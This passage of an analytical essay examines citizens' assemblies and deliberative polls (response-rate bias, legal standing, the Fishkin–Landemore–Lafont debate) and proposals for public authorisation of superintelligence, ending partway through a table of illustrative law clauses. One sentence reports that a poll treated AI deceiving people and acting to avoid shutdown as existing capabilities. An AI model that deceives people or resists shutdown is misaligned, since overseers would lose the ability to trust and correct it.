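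Denmark and Madrid are a different kind of exception, because politicians there openly changed the rules to end the arrangement. Mongolia's parliament came closest to defiance in 2022, if the broader polling law applied, but there is no sign that it acknowledged breaking that law. There have probably been more such failures than the record shows. Rikki Dean, a political scientist at the University of Southampton, told Swissinfo that researchers often concentrate on the best cases and know little about the failures.

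### What a low response rate does

In Mongolia, 85% of the people invited to the 2017 poll attended, while in Ostbelgien 11.5% accepted the first invitation. The real gap is smaller, because the Mongolian invitations went only to people who had already been interviewed and had apparently said they could travel.

A fairer comparison starts with the 1,568 people the office first selected. Their response rate was between 43%, if everyone the office did not invite was unwilling to come, and 82%, if those people were as willing as the ones it invited.

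| Body | Starting point | Share who came or were willing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mongolia, 2017 | 1,568 people selected | 43% to 82% |
| South Korea, 2017 | People reached by telephone | About 15% |
| Ostbelgien, 2019 | 1,000 letters | 11.5% |
| British Columbia, 2004 | 23,034 letters | 7.4% |
| Madrid, 2019 | 30,000 households | 3.8% |

If *r* is the share of invited people who accept and *d* is the difference in opinion between those who accept and those who refuse, the panel will on average misstate the population's opinion by (1 − *r*) × *d*. For example, if 60% of those who accept favour a proposal but only 50% of those who refuse do, the panel overstates public support by 1.8 points when 82% accept. When only 11.5% accept, it overstates support by almost 9 points, so a public split about 51 to 49 would appear as 60 to 40 on the panel.

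Inviting more people does not reduce this error, and the usual margin of error does not include it. A panel with a low response rate may still be unbiased, because those who accept may think much like those who refuse. But any claim that the panel speaks for the public depends heavily on assuming that they do.

Stratification removes the part of *d* that comes from traits in the quotas, such as education, but not the part that comes from enthusiasm for the subject. Andri Heimann, who managed a Swiss pilot assembly on climate, conceded in Swissinfo's *Can citizens’ assemblies strengthen Swiss democracy?* that climate deniers and people uninterested in the subject were probably under-represented.

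Quotas can cover opinions too. South Korea balanced its participants by their view of the reactors, and Oregon balances its panels by party. This helps considerably, but opponents who agree to come may still be milder or more trusting than those who stay at home. Dean expects recruitment to become harder if right-wing voters see assemblies as a left-wing project and decline to attend.

A low response rate matters less if the whole electorate votes afterwards, because voters can reject what an unrepresentative panel proposes. This check also depends on voters knowing about the panel. Chwalisz reports that in an exit poll after Ireland's abortion referendum, 66% of voters had heard of the citizens' assembly and 70% knew that its members were randomly selected. When a percentage from the panel's own poll has legal effect, as in Mongolia, there is no such check, so a high response rate is worth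 paying for.

### How rare these laws are

Few deliberative bodies are permanent, though the counts differ. OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* covers 716 deliberative processes in 28 member countries between 1979 and 2023 and finds 19 permanent cases, 13 of them local. OECD's *Innovative citizen participation* counts 41 institutionalised cases in 2023, up from 22 in 2020, in a database of 733. The second count probably uses a looser test, since it accepts "cultural" as well as legal recurrence. The two counts suggest that roughly 3% to 6% of cases are permanent, though one permanent body can run many processes.

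Calling a citizens' body "institutionalised" can overstate its legal standing. *Does Federalism Facilitate Permanent Minipublics?* (Veri and Stojanović, 2026) re-examined 39 cases, most of which the OECD had classed as institutionalised, and sorted them into four groups by level of government, recurrence and strength of legal basis. Only one group, made up of nine recurring regional bodies, stood out for firm legal standing. The ten cases in the national group were typically one-offs.

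Six of the nine regional bodies were in federal countries, but federal politics may have little to do with it. A region needs its own legislature to pass something like Ostbelgien's decree, and federal countries have such regions by definition. In Belgium, the extreme case, four parliaments have set up permanent citizens' assemblies, according to *Institutionalizing citizens' assemblies in Belgium* (2025).

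Nobody has a complete count. Veri and Stojanović relied mainly on OECD data, which leaves out Mongolia, one of the few countries with a national mandate. The 2026 list in Mehr Demokratie's *Permanent citizens' assemblies worldwide* has 38 entries, most of them cities. Only four entries mention a law, municipal statute or legislature's decision as the basis, although some others, including Ostbelgien, have one. The list still includes Paris but omits Oregon and Mongolia. Its most notable newcomer is South Korea, which established a national climate assembly by law in 2026 and intends it to continue.

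### The Swiss dispute of 2026

In late February 2026, the Swiss canton of Geneva cancelled a citizens' assembly on democracy that was due to begin in March. A thousand people had registered. The centre-right majority in the cantonal parliament had objected that the project lacked a specific mandate and occupied a "vague institutional space", and critics also faulted the transparency of its funding. A statute could have supplied the mandate, but the same majority would have had to pass it.

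Geneva has given more political support to a smaller body that also lacks a firm legal basis, and that support has so far mattered more than legal form. Panels modelled on Oregon's wrote notices for voters in 2021 and 2024, and the canton intends to repeat them, according to Veri and Stojanović.

Heimann denies that assemblies are in crisis and expects their most exciting phase to start soon (*In Switzerland, the real debate on citizens’ assemblies begins now*, 2026). Welp argues that mini-publics are not a way to restore trust or stop populism (*Why citizens’ assemblies can’t tackle populism*, 2026). According to Fiket and colleagues, a study of citizen participation in Latin America that Welp worked on found that formal rules alone do not ensure success and that political embedding is vital.

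Vrydagh thinks assemblies will always depend on politicians' goodwill unless their conclusions carry more weight. He suggests, for example, giving assemblies a right to veto bills, which would force parliament to work with them. None of the laws in the table gives assemblies a veto, and creating one in Belgium would take a constitutional amendment.

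## Whether a randomly selected body should be able to bind a government

The veto Vrydagh suggests would let a few dozen unelected people stop a bill that an elected parliament wants to pass. Political theorists disagree about whether that could be democratic. Fishkin argues that governments should listen to a deliberating sample because it shows what an informed public would want. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, would go further and let people chosen by lot make law. Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, objects to giving them final authority over everyone who did not take part.

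### What an informed public would want

Fishkin's case for acting on deliberative polls starts from a weakness of ordinary polls. One vote among millions almost never changes the result, so most people have little reason to study a subject like pension policy, and polls on it mainly record their reactions to headlines. A government can follow those reactions, ignore the public, or ask a sample of citizens after they have studied the question.

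Fishkin gives the example of Japan, which in 2011 was considering replacing its pay-as-you-go state pension with individual investment funds. In a deliberative poll, support for the funds fell from 69% to 29% once participants had thought about carrying the investment risk themselves. Fishkin compares acting on the earlier figure to taking a jury's vote before the trial.

This is a good reason to prefer one poll to another, but it doesn't show that either should bind anyone. A doctor who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation still needs the patient's consent. Fishkin seems to accept this distinction between predicting consent and getting it. *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (Lafont 2017) opens with a line from Fishkin that distinguishes several hundred people speaking for a nation from the citizens speaking for themselves. He mostly wants elected politicians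 to take up the results, which leaves the decision with the politicians.

### Landemore's case for making law by lot

Landemore argues in *Open Democracy* that elections give power to unusual people and that a lottery would share it more equally. Terry Bouricius, a former Vermont state representative, gives an example in Jacobin's *Sortition Can Help Cure What Ails Our Democracy* (2025). While working on a housing bill, he looked for tenants among the House's 150 members and found only one, although a third of Vermonters rented. A simple lottery would nearly always have seated between 39 and 61 tenants.

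Landemore would center government on an assembly of between 150 and about 1,000 people, chosen by lot, that could legislate on any subject. Citizens could send it proposals and force referendums. She would accept an elected executive if it were clearly subordinate to the assembly. She expects established democracies to combine such assemblies with elected parliaments, but warns that adding assemblies without taking power from parliaments could cause paralysis. In 2026 she applied her ideas to AI.

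Landemore set out these views in a symposium on the book, where several scholars raised objections. Joshua Cohen pointed out that elected governments had authorised all of her modern cases, such as Iceland and France, so they offer little evidence of how an assembly would work without an elected government. Landemore concedes that no large modern country has run a democracy without elections. She relies partly on ancient Athens, where citizens regarded councillors and judges chosen by lot as acting for the whole community. But those councillors prepared business for an assembly that any citizen could attend, so Athenians who weren't chosen could still vote on that business.

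Christopher Achen, a political scientist at Princeton, disputed the claim that these bodies resemble the public, noting that well-educated people had more than double their proper share of seats in the assemblies in British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands. Landemore replied, correctly, that elected parliaments are far less representative. But a skewed membership weakens an assembly's claim to power more than a parliament's, because an assembly chosen by lot has little besides its resemblance to the public to justify its power, while members of parliament can point to the voters who chose them and can remove them.

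### Lafont's objection

Lafont thinks supporters of powerful mini-publics undermine their own case by wanting members to resemble the public and also wanting deliberation to improve the members' opinions. If better opinions justify the power, a panel of experts might do better, or a panel that included foreigners and left out anyone likely to be biased. But if the power is justified by resemblance, deliberation weakens the justification, because members who change their minds no longer think as the public does.

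The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because one can reasonably want a group with the public's values and better information than the public has, and neither experts nor an ordinary poll would provide both. Lafont's argument about the individual citizen is stronger. Lee (2024), in *Empowered Mini-Publics*, counts it among the more persuasive criticisms of using mini-publics to make policy. People disagree about values as well as facts. Someone who trusts Oxfam on poverty can't also trust the opposite advice from a chamber of commerce. A representative sample will include people who agree with each, and an outsider doesn't know which side the majority will take.

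In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) calls following the majority of a randomly selected body "blind deference". In her account, a person defers blindly if she has no reason to expect the decision to match the one she would have made with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but one who knows little about a subject and follows a party that shares her values does not.

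By this definition, I think Lafont overstates her case. If 60% of a truly representative sample ends up supporting a proposal, someone who doesn't know which side she would have joined has a 60% chance of agreeing with the majority. That gives her some reason, though a weak one, to expect that she would agree. Lafont accepts a similar point from the philosopher Robert Goodin, who cites a proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives a person her way more often than any other rule. Lafont agrees that deferring to a majority for that reason is not blind.

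The calculation also supports her objection when the vote is close, since a 52% majority is barely a better guide than a coin toss. Her objection also holds for people who know in advance that they belong to a minority. A person who believes that human life begins at conception, for example, can expect to lose most votes on editing the genes of embryos, however well the panel deliberates. Requiring a large majority would help with close results, but would protect that minority only if its members had enough votes to block a decision.

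People who lose an election also live under a government whose values they reject, but they can campaign to remove it, whereas a panel has usually disbanded before anyone feels the effects of its decision. *A militant defence of democracy* (Lafont, 2020) raises this lack of accountability as a separate worry. It seems to me the more serious one, because it applies even to people who had good reason to expect the panel to agree with them.

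### Four ways to answer it

One answer to the objection Lafont develops in *Democracy Without Shortcuts* is to give an elected chamber a say as well. According to *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), one of a series of replies to the book on the blog Equality by Lot, deference to a chamber chosen by lot need not be blind if its bills must also go to an elected house, where the public can examine them. This deals with much of the accountability problem because voters can punish the elected house, but the randomly selected chamber then no longer binds the government by itself.

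Landemore relies more on referendums, which she considers necessary for the legitimacy of the whole system. A referendum gives everyone a vote, but most voters will not have heard the evidence, as the gap between British Columbia's assembly and its electorate suggests. Lafont also worries about voters who copy the panel. If their votes raised support for a measure from 65% to 80%, its opponents would face an apparent consensus that few people had thought about. To avoid both problems, Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman have proposed Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which the state would pay every voter to deliberate locally. Lafont likes the idea, but no country has tried it, and it would be expensive.

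Rotation is a weaker answer. It stops one group from holding on to power, and over time it gives everyone an equal chance of a seat, but in a large country that chance is tiny. Rotation also makes removal useless as a sanction, because members leave anyway.

Published reasons let outsiders judge whether they would have agreed. In the Japanese case, Fishkin says, anyone could see that the investment risk had changed people's minds. Lafont replies that a citizen who checks the reasons is trusting her own judgement and no longer the panel's. That is true, and many supporters would be happy with it. It is harder to justify binding a citizen who reads the reasons and disagrees, since they are valuable to her mainly if she can use them to get the decision changed. A deliberative poll is at a disadvantage here because its participants don't write down their reasons.

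In *Constituency Juries* (2026), the political theorist Bruno Leipold proposes using juries chosen by lottery to strengthen elections. Each elected representative would regularly have to account for their actions to a jury, which could sanction them but would not make law.

### How far the comparison with juries goes

Trial juries show that modern states already let randomly selected people make binding decisions of great importance. Landemore argues that since people accept juries that answer to nobody in important ways, they can accept some of the same in a citizens' assembly. Ethan Leib, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks the comparison also shows what such bodies need. In the Mansbridge symposium, he makes three points:

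- Jurors answer a narrow question under strict procedures. Their success may not carry over to open-ended policy.
- Courts teach jurors their role. A juror who said she was voting in her own interest would be told she had misunderstood it. In the French climate assembly, by contrast, 35% of the 150 members said they spoke only in their own name, and only 22 members claimed to speak for the public. Leib suggests that members take an oath.
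- Jurors work inside a court system whose judges can stop things from going badly wrong.

Juries also get their authority from a different source than policy panels do. Lafont notes that courts exclude potential jurors who are likely to be biased and do not try to mirror the population. A policy panel's claim to speak for the public depends on resembling it, and a panel that excluded everyone with a strong opinion would lose that resemblance.

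A criminal jury applies a law that elected legislators wrote, usually to a single defendant. Criminal procedure also guards more against convicting an innocent person than against acquitting a guilty one. The prosecution has to meet a high standard of proof, a jury that cannot agree does not convict, and a convicted person can appeal. The jury is therefore a better model for a panel that applies a legal test to one case, with a safe default if it is unsure, than for a general legislature.

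### Making law, blocking it and lifting a ban

The strength of Lafont's objection depends on what a mini-public can do, but people on both sides often write about "binding" or "empowered" mini-publics as if they all had the same kind of power.

| Power | If the group agrees | If the group refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make law | Everyone must obey a new rule | Existing law stays |
| Veto a bill | Parliament's bill becomes law | Existing law stays |
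| Permit an exception to a ban | Somebody may do what the law forbade | The ban stays |

The objection applies fully to a randomly selected body that makes law by itself, because it imposes new duties on everyone without the agreement of anyone voters can remove.

A veto is easier to defend because every new law still needs the support of elected politicians. The legal scholar Ronald van Crombrugge proposed assemblies that would examine citizens' proposals and send only the successful ones to parliament. Lafont endorses the idea, although it would give the assemblies something close to a veto. She also defends courts that strike down legislation, partly because they give the losing side reasons it can use to challenge the decision later. A citizens' veto with written reasons and a right to resubmit the bill would have much the same advantage.

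But a veto can also harm people who had no part in the decision. If a panel blocked a law on air pollution, for example, they would go on breathing dirty air. This objection is weaker for vetoes mainly because voters could elect politicians who would try again. A veto that parliament could never overcome would therefore lose most of this advantage.

The most complicated case is a panel that can permit exceptions to a ban. Suppose a country bans editing the genes of human embryos but lets a citizens' panel approve exceptions. If parliament must also approve each one, the panel has a veto and the points above apply. If the panel's approval is enough, a few hundred people can expose everyone to a risk that no elected politician has accepted. It also matters whether the decision can be undone. Lafont's defence of courts depends on the losers being able to reopen the debate, but winning it later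 would help them little if the edited genes had already passed to later generations. Where the harm could be irreversible, her objection seems to me at least as strong against letting a panel grant exceptions alone as against letting it make law.

A supporter could reply that parliament consented to the panel's power by writing it into law. Lafont rejects this kind of reply, because citizens who authorise a dictator do not live in a democracy even if they can later withdraw their consent. Comparing the panel to a dictator is too harsh if its delegated power is narrow, since parliaments routinely let regulators license medicines. But those regulators apply criteria that legislators have set, and a panel with no criteria would be making policy.

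For new technologies with unpredictable consequences, such as gene editing, Lafont would instead have mini-publics find out which decisions could seriously affect people's lives and rights. They would then alert the public so that it could debate those decisions. This would suit a subject that few people had heard of, but it would offer no protection if a developer went ahead before the debate had finished.

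### Whether people who took no part accept the result

Lafont points out that surveys cannot settle whether a body deserves its authority. They can still help predict whether the public would tolerate its decisions.

The most direct test of binding against advisory power is a small study from May 2019, in which 167 students at the University of Stuttgart rated imaginary citizens' forums. The forums differed in several ways at once, including their size (20, 100 or 500 members) and the majority behind their decisions (52%, 64% or 88%). They also had one of four levels of authority: advice that officials could rework, advice published unchanged, a proposal that went to a referendum, or a binding decision. The students preferred forums with minimal, clearly limited authority, and they cared a great deal about how representative the members were. Their ratings also depended on the importance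 of the issue and on whether they agreed with the outcome.

Students are not typical voters, and the researchers had first shown them arguments for and against such forums, including Lafont's. Those arguments left them better informed when they answered, but may have made them warier of binding power. None of the four levels was a veto or a power to lift a ban.

A study in Northern Ireland, which combined a public survey with an experiment and interviews with politicians, got a more favourable result. The public supported letting a citizens' assembly make decisions, even ones they disagreed with, though people with strong ideological views were less supportive. Elected politicians opposed this but were more open to an assembly that makes recommendations. The public's support is compatible with the earlier result, because people can accept a binding decision and still prefer an advisory body.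 Northern Ireland's parties share power and have repeatedly failed to form a government, which may make an assembly look better there than elsewhere.

Earlier research on political decisions in general found that liking the outcome had the strongest effect on whether people accepted it. But according to Lafont, the political scientists James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien found that people were also more likely to accept an assembly's conclusions if they saw its members as like themselves, even after allowing for whether they liked the result. The same people wanted the assembly to include members from the opposing side. In an experiment linked to Luxembourg's 2022 climate assembly, people who had been neutral or hostile towards mini-publics became more willing to accept the outcome when they learned that groups like theirs were fairly represented.

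Another experiment compared citizens' assemblies with other sources of advice. Advice from an assembly made a parliamentary decision seem more legitimate, but advice from experts and public consultations had a larger effect. An assembly's advice did not make a referendum seem more legitimate, since people already rated referendums highly. The gains were largest among people who disliked the policy, yet they were no more willing to accept it. A panel's approval may therefore not win over the losing side, even if it makes the decision seem more legitimate to them.

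*Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) reports an experiment in Ireland, with 1,309 respondents, that varied whether politicians followed a mini-public's non-binding recommendations. Involving a mini-public made decisions seem more legitimate to the wider public, but only when politicians did what it recommended. A government that overrules an advisory citizens' body, as the law allows, may therefore gain no public trust from having convened it.

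## Proposals to give the public a formal say over superintelligence

Many people have called for the public to have a say over superintelligence, but few have proposed giving that say legal force. Some ask for public approval without explaining how to obtain it. Others have designed citizens' bodies in some detail, but most of these bodies would advise companies and governments.

### Public buy-in without a procedure

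The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and once the project has "strong public buy-in". Its first signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) counts more than 133,000 signatures and notes that Britain's House of Lords debated a moratorium in early 2026. The signatures do not amount to public buy-in, because signatories select themselves. The statement does not specify a vote, a threshold or a body to judge whether the public has agreed.

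This vagueness drew criticism at once. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, objected that any concrete version of the ban would be much less pleasant to sign, and that he did not see how existing research could continue under an "until proven safe" rule. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, replied that people had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to carry out. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed the statement, recounts the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He sees the statement as a way for people to learn how many others share their view before detailed policy is written. That is a fair defence of a petition, but a legislature would have to define "strong public buy-in" before enacting it.

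### What the 64% measured

The institute released a poll with the statement, for which the firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The firm's report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), gives the definition shown to respondents: AI systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The possible answers included never developing such AI, developing it only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe, developing it through normal business processes, and developing it as quickly as possible.

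The headline figure of 64% combines the first two answers. In Bryson Gillette's results, 30% wanted superhuman AI never to be developed, which leaves about 34% who would allow it once it was safe. Neither answer mentions public approval, so the poll shows support for something like the statement's first condition but gives no information about the second. The 30% who answered "never" also want a stricter rule than the statement proposes.

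*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that 5% of Americans support the status quo of fast, unregulated development, but this figure counts only people who chose "as quickly as possible". Roughly another 11% chose normal business processes, which describes the status quo at least as well. Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence counts everyone who did not pick the fastest option, including people with no opinion. Even with both groups combined, the lead is 64% to 16%, and no plausible rewording of the question would reverse it.

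Learning about AI during deliberation could make people more or less cautious, and the poll can't settle which. Of the respondents who did best on 16 questions about what AI can already do, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those who did worst. But answering that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down counted as correct, so a high score partly reflects belief in the risks. Respondents who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were less cautious, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development.

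Respondents also preferred that others decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. Their first choice was international scientific organisations, followed closely by national regulators. Frazier (2026) observes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indications of how people would judge particular proposals.

### Who could lift a ban

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is the most detailed design for a prohibition. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, drafted it as a complete treaty. It would prohibit training an AI system with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took to train, and would require approval and monitoring above 10²². It would also restrict research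 that leads towards superintelligence. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council.

The treaty has no end date, and a country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- Researchers have solved problems in AI alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) for years.
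- Experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and proliferation.
- A globally monitored project develops AI with due caution.

World leaders could add other conditions, such as a plan for mass unemployment. Scher and colleagues quote the 2025 statement in their introduction and present the treaty as a practical version of the ban it calls for, but their suggested conditions cover only the statement's scientific requirement and omit public buy-in. They leave the details open, so governments could add public buy-in, but under the suggested conditions they wouldn't have to.

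*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how such a treaty would end. None of the arms-control and environmental agreements Finke surveys states a condition that would end the whole agreement. Finke compares seven possible approaches for AI, including a fixed time limit, expert consensus that the risk has fallen, and an absence of serious incidents. None of the seven involves a public vote. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the limits. If governments could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Deadlock would therefore favour developers, whereas under the treaty by Scher and colleagues it would keep the ban in place.

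Finke gives most weight to whether a condition accurately tracks the danger. A public vote would do badly on that test, because voters can approve something dangerous. It would be better suited to deciding how much danger to accept, which is where the public has the strongest claim to be heard. Finke notes that governments might assess the risk more or less conservatively than a council of experts. But even if everyone accepted the experts' estimate of a 1% chance of catastrophe, the experts would have no special authority to say whether 1% is low enough.

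In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), describes no role for the public and gives the bill little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. If it passed, a later Congress could lift the permanent ban with an ordinary act, without consulting anyone else.

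Other campaigners want to slow the development of superintelligence instead of banning it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a plan by six writers, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, to stretch development over perhaps a decade. They would slow research, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries. A decade would at least give the public time to deliberate.

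### Landemore's three tiers

Hélène Landemore would let assemblies chosen by lot make ordinary law, but her proposal for AI is more modest. Her *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) proposes a global "constitution" for AI, written in three stages that start quickly and become more thorough.

1. AI models would consult hundreds of millions of people through the chatbots they already use. The models would ask what people want from AI, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. A draft could be ready within months, broken down by region so that it did not hide disagreements.
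2. People would deliberate with one another online in real time, with AI systems as moderators. They would test the first draft and replace parts of it.
3. Countries and regions would hold citizens' assemblies, if possible with referendums. Their results would go to a global citizens' assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

If superintelligence arrived early, the world would at least have the first draft. Landemore compares the result's legal status to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners invoke. She expects states that refuse to take part to lose diplomatic credibility, access to joint safety research and favourable arrangements for buying chips. The last two are material penalties that governments would have to agree to impose, so the plan needs more than moral authority to work. It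 does not explain who would negotiate the penalties.

The first stage also has a sampling problem. Even a consultation of a billion chatbot users would be biased if they thought differently from everyone else. Bryson Gillette found that 27% of Americans who opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions had never used AI tools. A consultation run through chatbots would miss most of these non-users. Landemore concedes that the text would have limited legitimacy, but replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. That is a reasonable argument for a text people can amend, but a poor one for using the first draft to authorise superintelligence, because a mistake might be impossible to correct.

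Participants in the plan could say that AI should never exceed human abilities, and governments might come to treat that as a norm. But the plan is not designed to authorise anything, and none of its three questions is about whether a particular company may go ahead at a particular time.

Landemore's next proposal, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, came closer to that question. It argues for a global citizens' assembly to help pace AI development. Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating, but each player will stop cooperating if they expect the others to stop. On this view, AI companies and governments need assurance that their rivals are slowing down too, rather than a world authority to force them all to slow down. That assurance requires verification and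 a witness whom all sides trust. Inspectors hired by the companies can't provide it alone, because the companies define the limits that the inspectors check.

The argument makes a stronger case for having a witness than for making citizens the witness. A randomly selected assembly could credibly report what people are willing to accept, but it would depend on the same inspectors to find out whether a laboratory had secretly trained a larger model.

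### Which tasks suit an assembly

The forum author Xiyue draws this line more carefully. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, separates four tasks.

| Task | Xiyue's view |
| --- | --- |
| Say what society values and how much risk it will bear | Well suited to an assembly |
| Diagnose a technical incident | Unsuitable: too urgent and specialised, and the details may be dangerous to share |
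| Respond to an emergency | Officials should act, within limits an assembly helped set in advance |
| Review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately | Well suited to an assembly |

Authorising superintelligence does not fit into any one row because it combines a technical question, whether the system is controllable, with a question of values, whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The 2025 statement has a similar division, with scientists consulted on safety and the public asked for its support. This works if the experts broadly agree. If half of them expect catastrophe and half do not, citizens have to decide which experts to believe, which is close to the technical judgement Xiyue would keep away from them. Reviewing conduct afterwards is also of little use if the failure is irreversible.

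In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier proposes a council with more formal power over a narrower question. Its members, 100 randomly selected Americans, would train for three months and then serve two-year terms. They would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values an AI model should follow. Candidate constitutions could come from AI companies, research organisations or any group that collected 100,000 signatures. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three.

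No politician would have to approve the council's choice, so the council would have more direct authority than any of the eight bodies compared earlier. But a company could ignore the choice by giving up federal contracts, and the council could not stop anyone from building a more powerful model. Government and industry experts would also compile the training material, so the companies would help brief the people who set their standards.

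### What people have said so far

AI companies have already run several large public exercises, and California's government ran one in 2026. Landemore describes the main company exercises to show that her plan is feasible.

| Exercise | Participants | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for an AI model |
| Meta's Community Forums, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 each time, from several countries | Chatbots' openness with users, cultural sensitivity and data retention |
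| Anthropic's AI interviewer, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries, in one week | How people use AI and what they hope for |
| Engaged California, 2026 | Any resident who chose to take part | Priorities for AI policy |

None of these had legal standing. The 2023 exercise, in which Anthropic trained a test model on the public's principles, had the clearest result. In some areas, the test model's answers were less biased than the standard model's. The company did not make this its regular practice. A small internal team wrote the new constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, with help from the model and some outside experts.

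Engaged California came closest to asking about limits on AI. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), three ideas drew the most support: holding AI companies responsible for harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules on where and how people can use AI safely. One participant wanted companies to test models for bias before release. The state says the results will help guide policy, which is a weak commitment.

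The results in the table are mostly about how AI should behave and what it should be used for, so they are weak evidence of what a deliberating public would decide about superintelligence. Californians who asked for rules on using AI may also want a ban on superintelligence, or may never have considered one. The 2025 interviews were not deliberation, because users talked to an AI system and not to one another.

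### Too slow, too national, too easy to steer

AI develops much faster than most parliaments legislate, and critics doubt that citizens' assemblies could keep up. Vergne, in *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, replies that several citizens' juries could work in parallel on subjects such as safety and the economic transition, with another jury to resolve conflicts between them. He notes that France's climate convention produced 149 proposals in only seven long weekends. He also says that more than 60% of them are now policy, but Swissinfo reports that the authorities carried out very few. The two probably count partly adopted proposals differently.

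Polls on a single subject provide better evidence on speed. South Korea settled the future of two reactors in about three months, and Mongolia held its first national poll 22 days after parliament ordered it, although both had trouble with the briefing material. Delay is a serious objection mainly when companies can keep building while an assembly meets. It matters much less if a ban is already in force, because a slower decision extends the ban.

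National borders pose a harder problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An American assembly that refused permission might therefore only delay superintelligence by about that long and change who built it. Vergne cites ten European panels, with about 2,000 randomly selected citizens in total, as proof that people can deliberate across countries. The panels do show this, but they advised institutions that already made law for the whole continent, and no such institution exists for the world.

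Landemore would have the United Nations convene the global assembly. A 2023 article in Fortune had imagined a global assembly that would set boundaries for AI while local ones wrote specific policies. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI is trying to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance. For a global assembly's verdict to take effect, the American and Chinese governments would still need to act on it.

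Companies could also steer a public process, especially one that runs on their products. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading AI models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent, in some cases more secular or individualist than those of any society. She suggests having several models argue with one another, leaving a record of the positions they took and abandoned. She admits that a handful of companies would still control all the models, and relies on later stages, which have human participants and public money, to correct the result.

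Vergne argues that random selection protects against capture. It makes members hard to lobby before anyone knows who they are, but it doesn't stop anyone from influencing the briefing, the choice of experts or the wording of the question. By September, Landemore and Tang wanted their assembly to be independent of both AI companies and national governments. It would then have to find funding elsewhere, as Oregon's panels have had to.

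## What a law requiring a deliberative poll before superintelligence would have to say

None of these proposals contains the text of a law that would make building superintelligence depend on the public's answer. The ten clauses below illustrate what such a law could contain. They are based on the earlier cases, and nobody has introduced them as a bill. They assume that the United States has already banned superintelligence, and they cover one developer's request for authorization to build one system.

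| Clause | What the illustrative law says | Case that suggests it | Failure it guards against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Activity | The ban covers AI systems above a set amount of training computation or above set scores on capability tests | The draft treaty's computing limits | A gap in scope, like the French bioethics rule that missed members' bills |
| 2. Trigger | The developer needs authorization before training starts and before any internal use | Shin-Gori 5 and 6, almost 29% complete before the public deliberated | Money already spent influencing the answer |
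| 3. Safety evidence | A board of scientists must certify that people can control the system, and must estimate the remaining risk | Denmark's technology board, for which outside organisations nominated most members | Citizens having to settle a technical dispute |
| 4. Question and briefing | The act fixes the question, and each side writes half of the arguments | South Korea's briefing book | Officials reading what they like into a vague answer, as in Mongolia |
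| 5. Sample | At least 669 adults, balanced by initial opinion, and at least half of those first drawn must take part | Mongolia's attendance and South Korea's balancing | A panel of enthusiasts |
| 6. Threshold | Two thirds of all participants must approve, and undecided people count as a no | British Columbia's 60% rule | Approval by chance |
| 7. Default rule | Without that majority the ban stays, and nobody may resubmit the project for two years | Mongolia's eight-year bar after a failed referendum | A law that is silent about a no |
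| 8. Funding | Large AI developers pay a fixed yearly levy | Michigan's guaranteed budget | Dependence on donations, as in Oregon |
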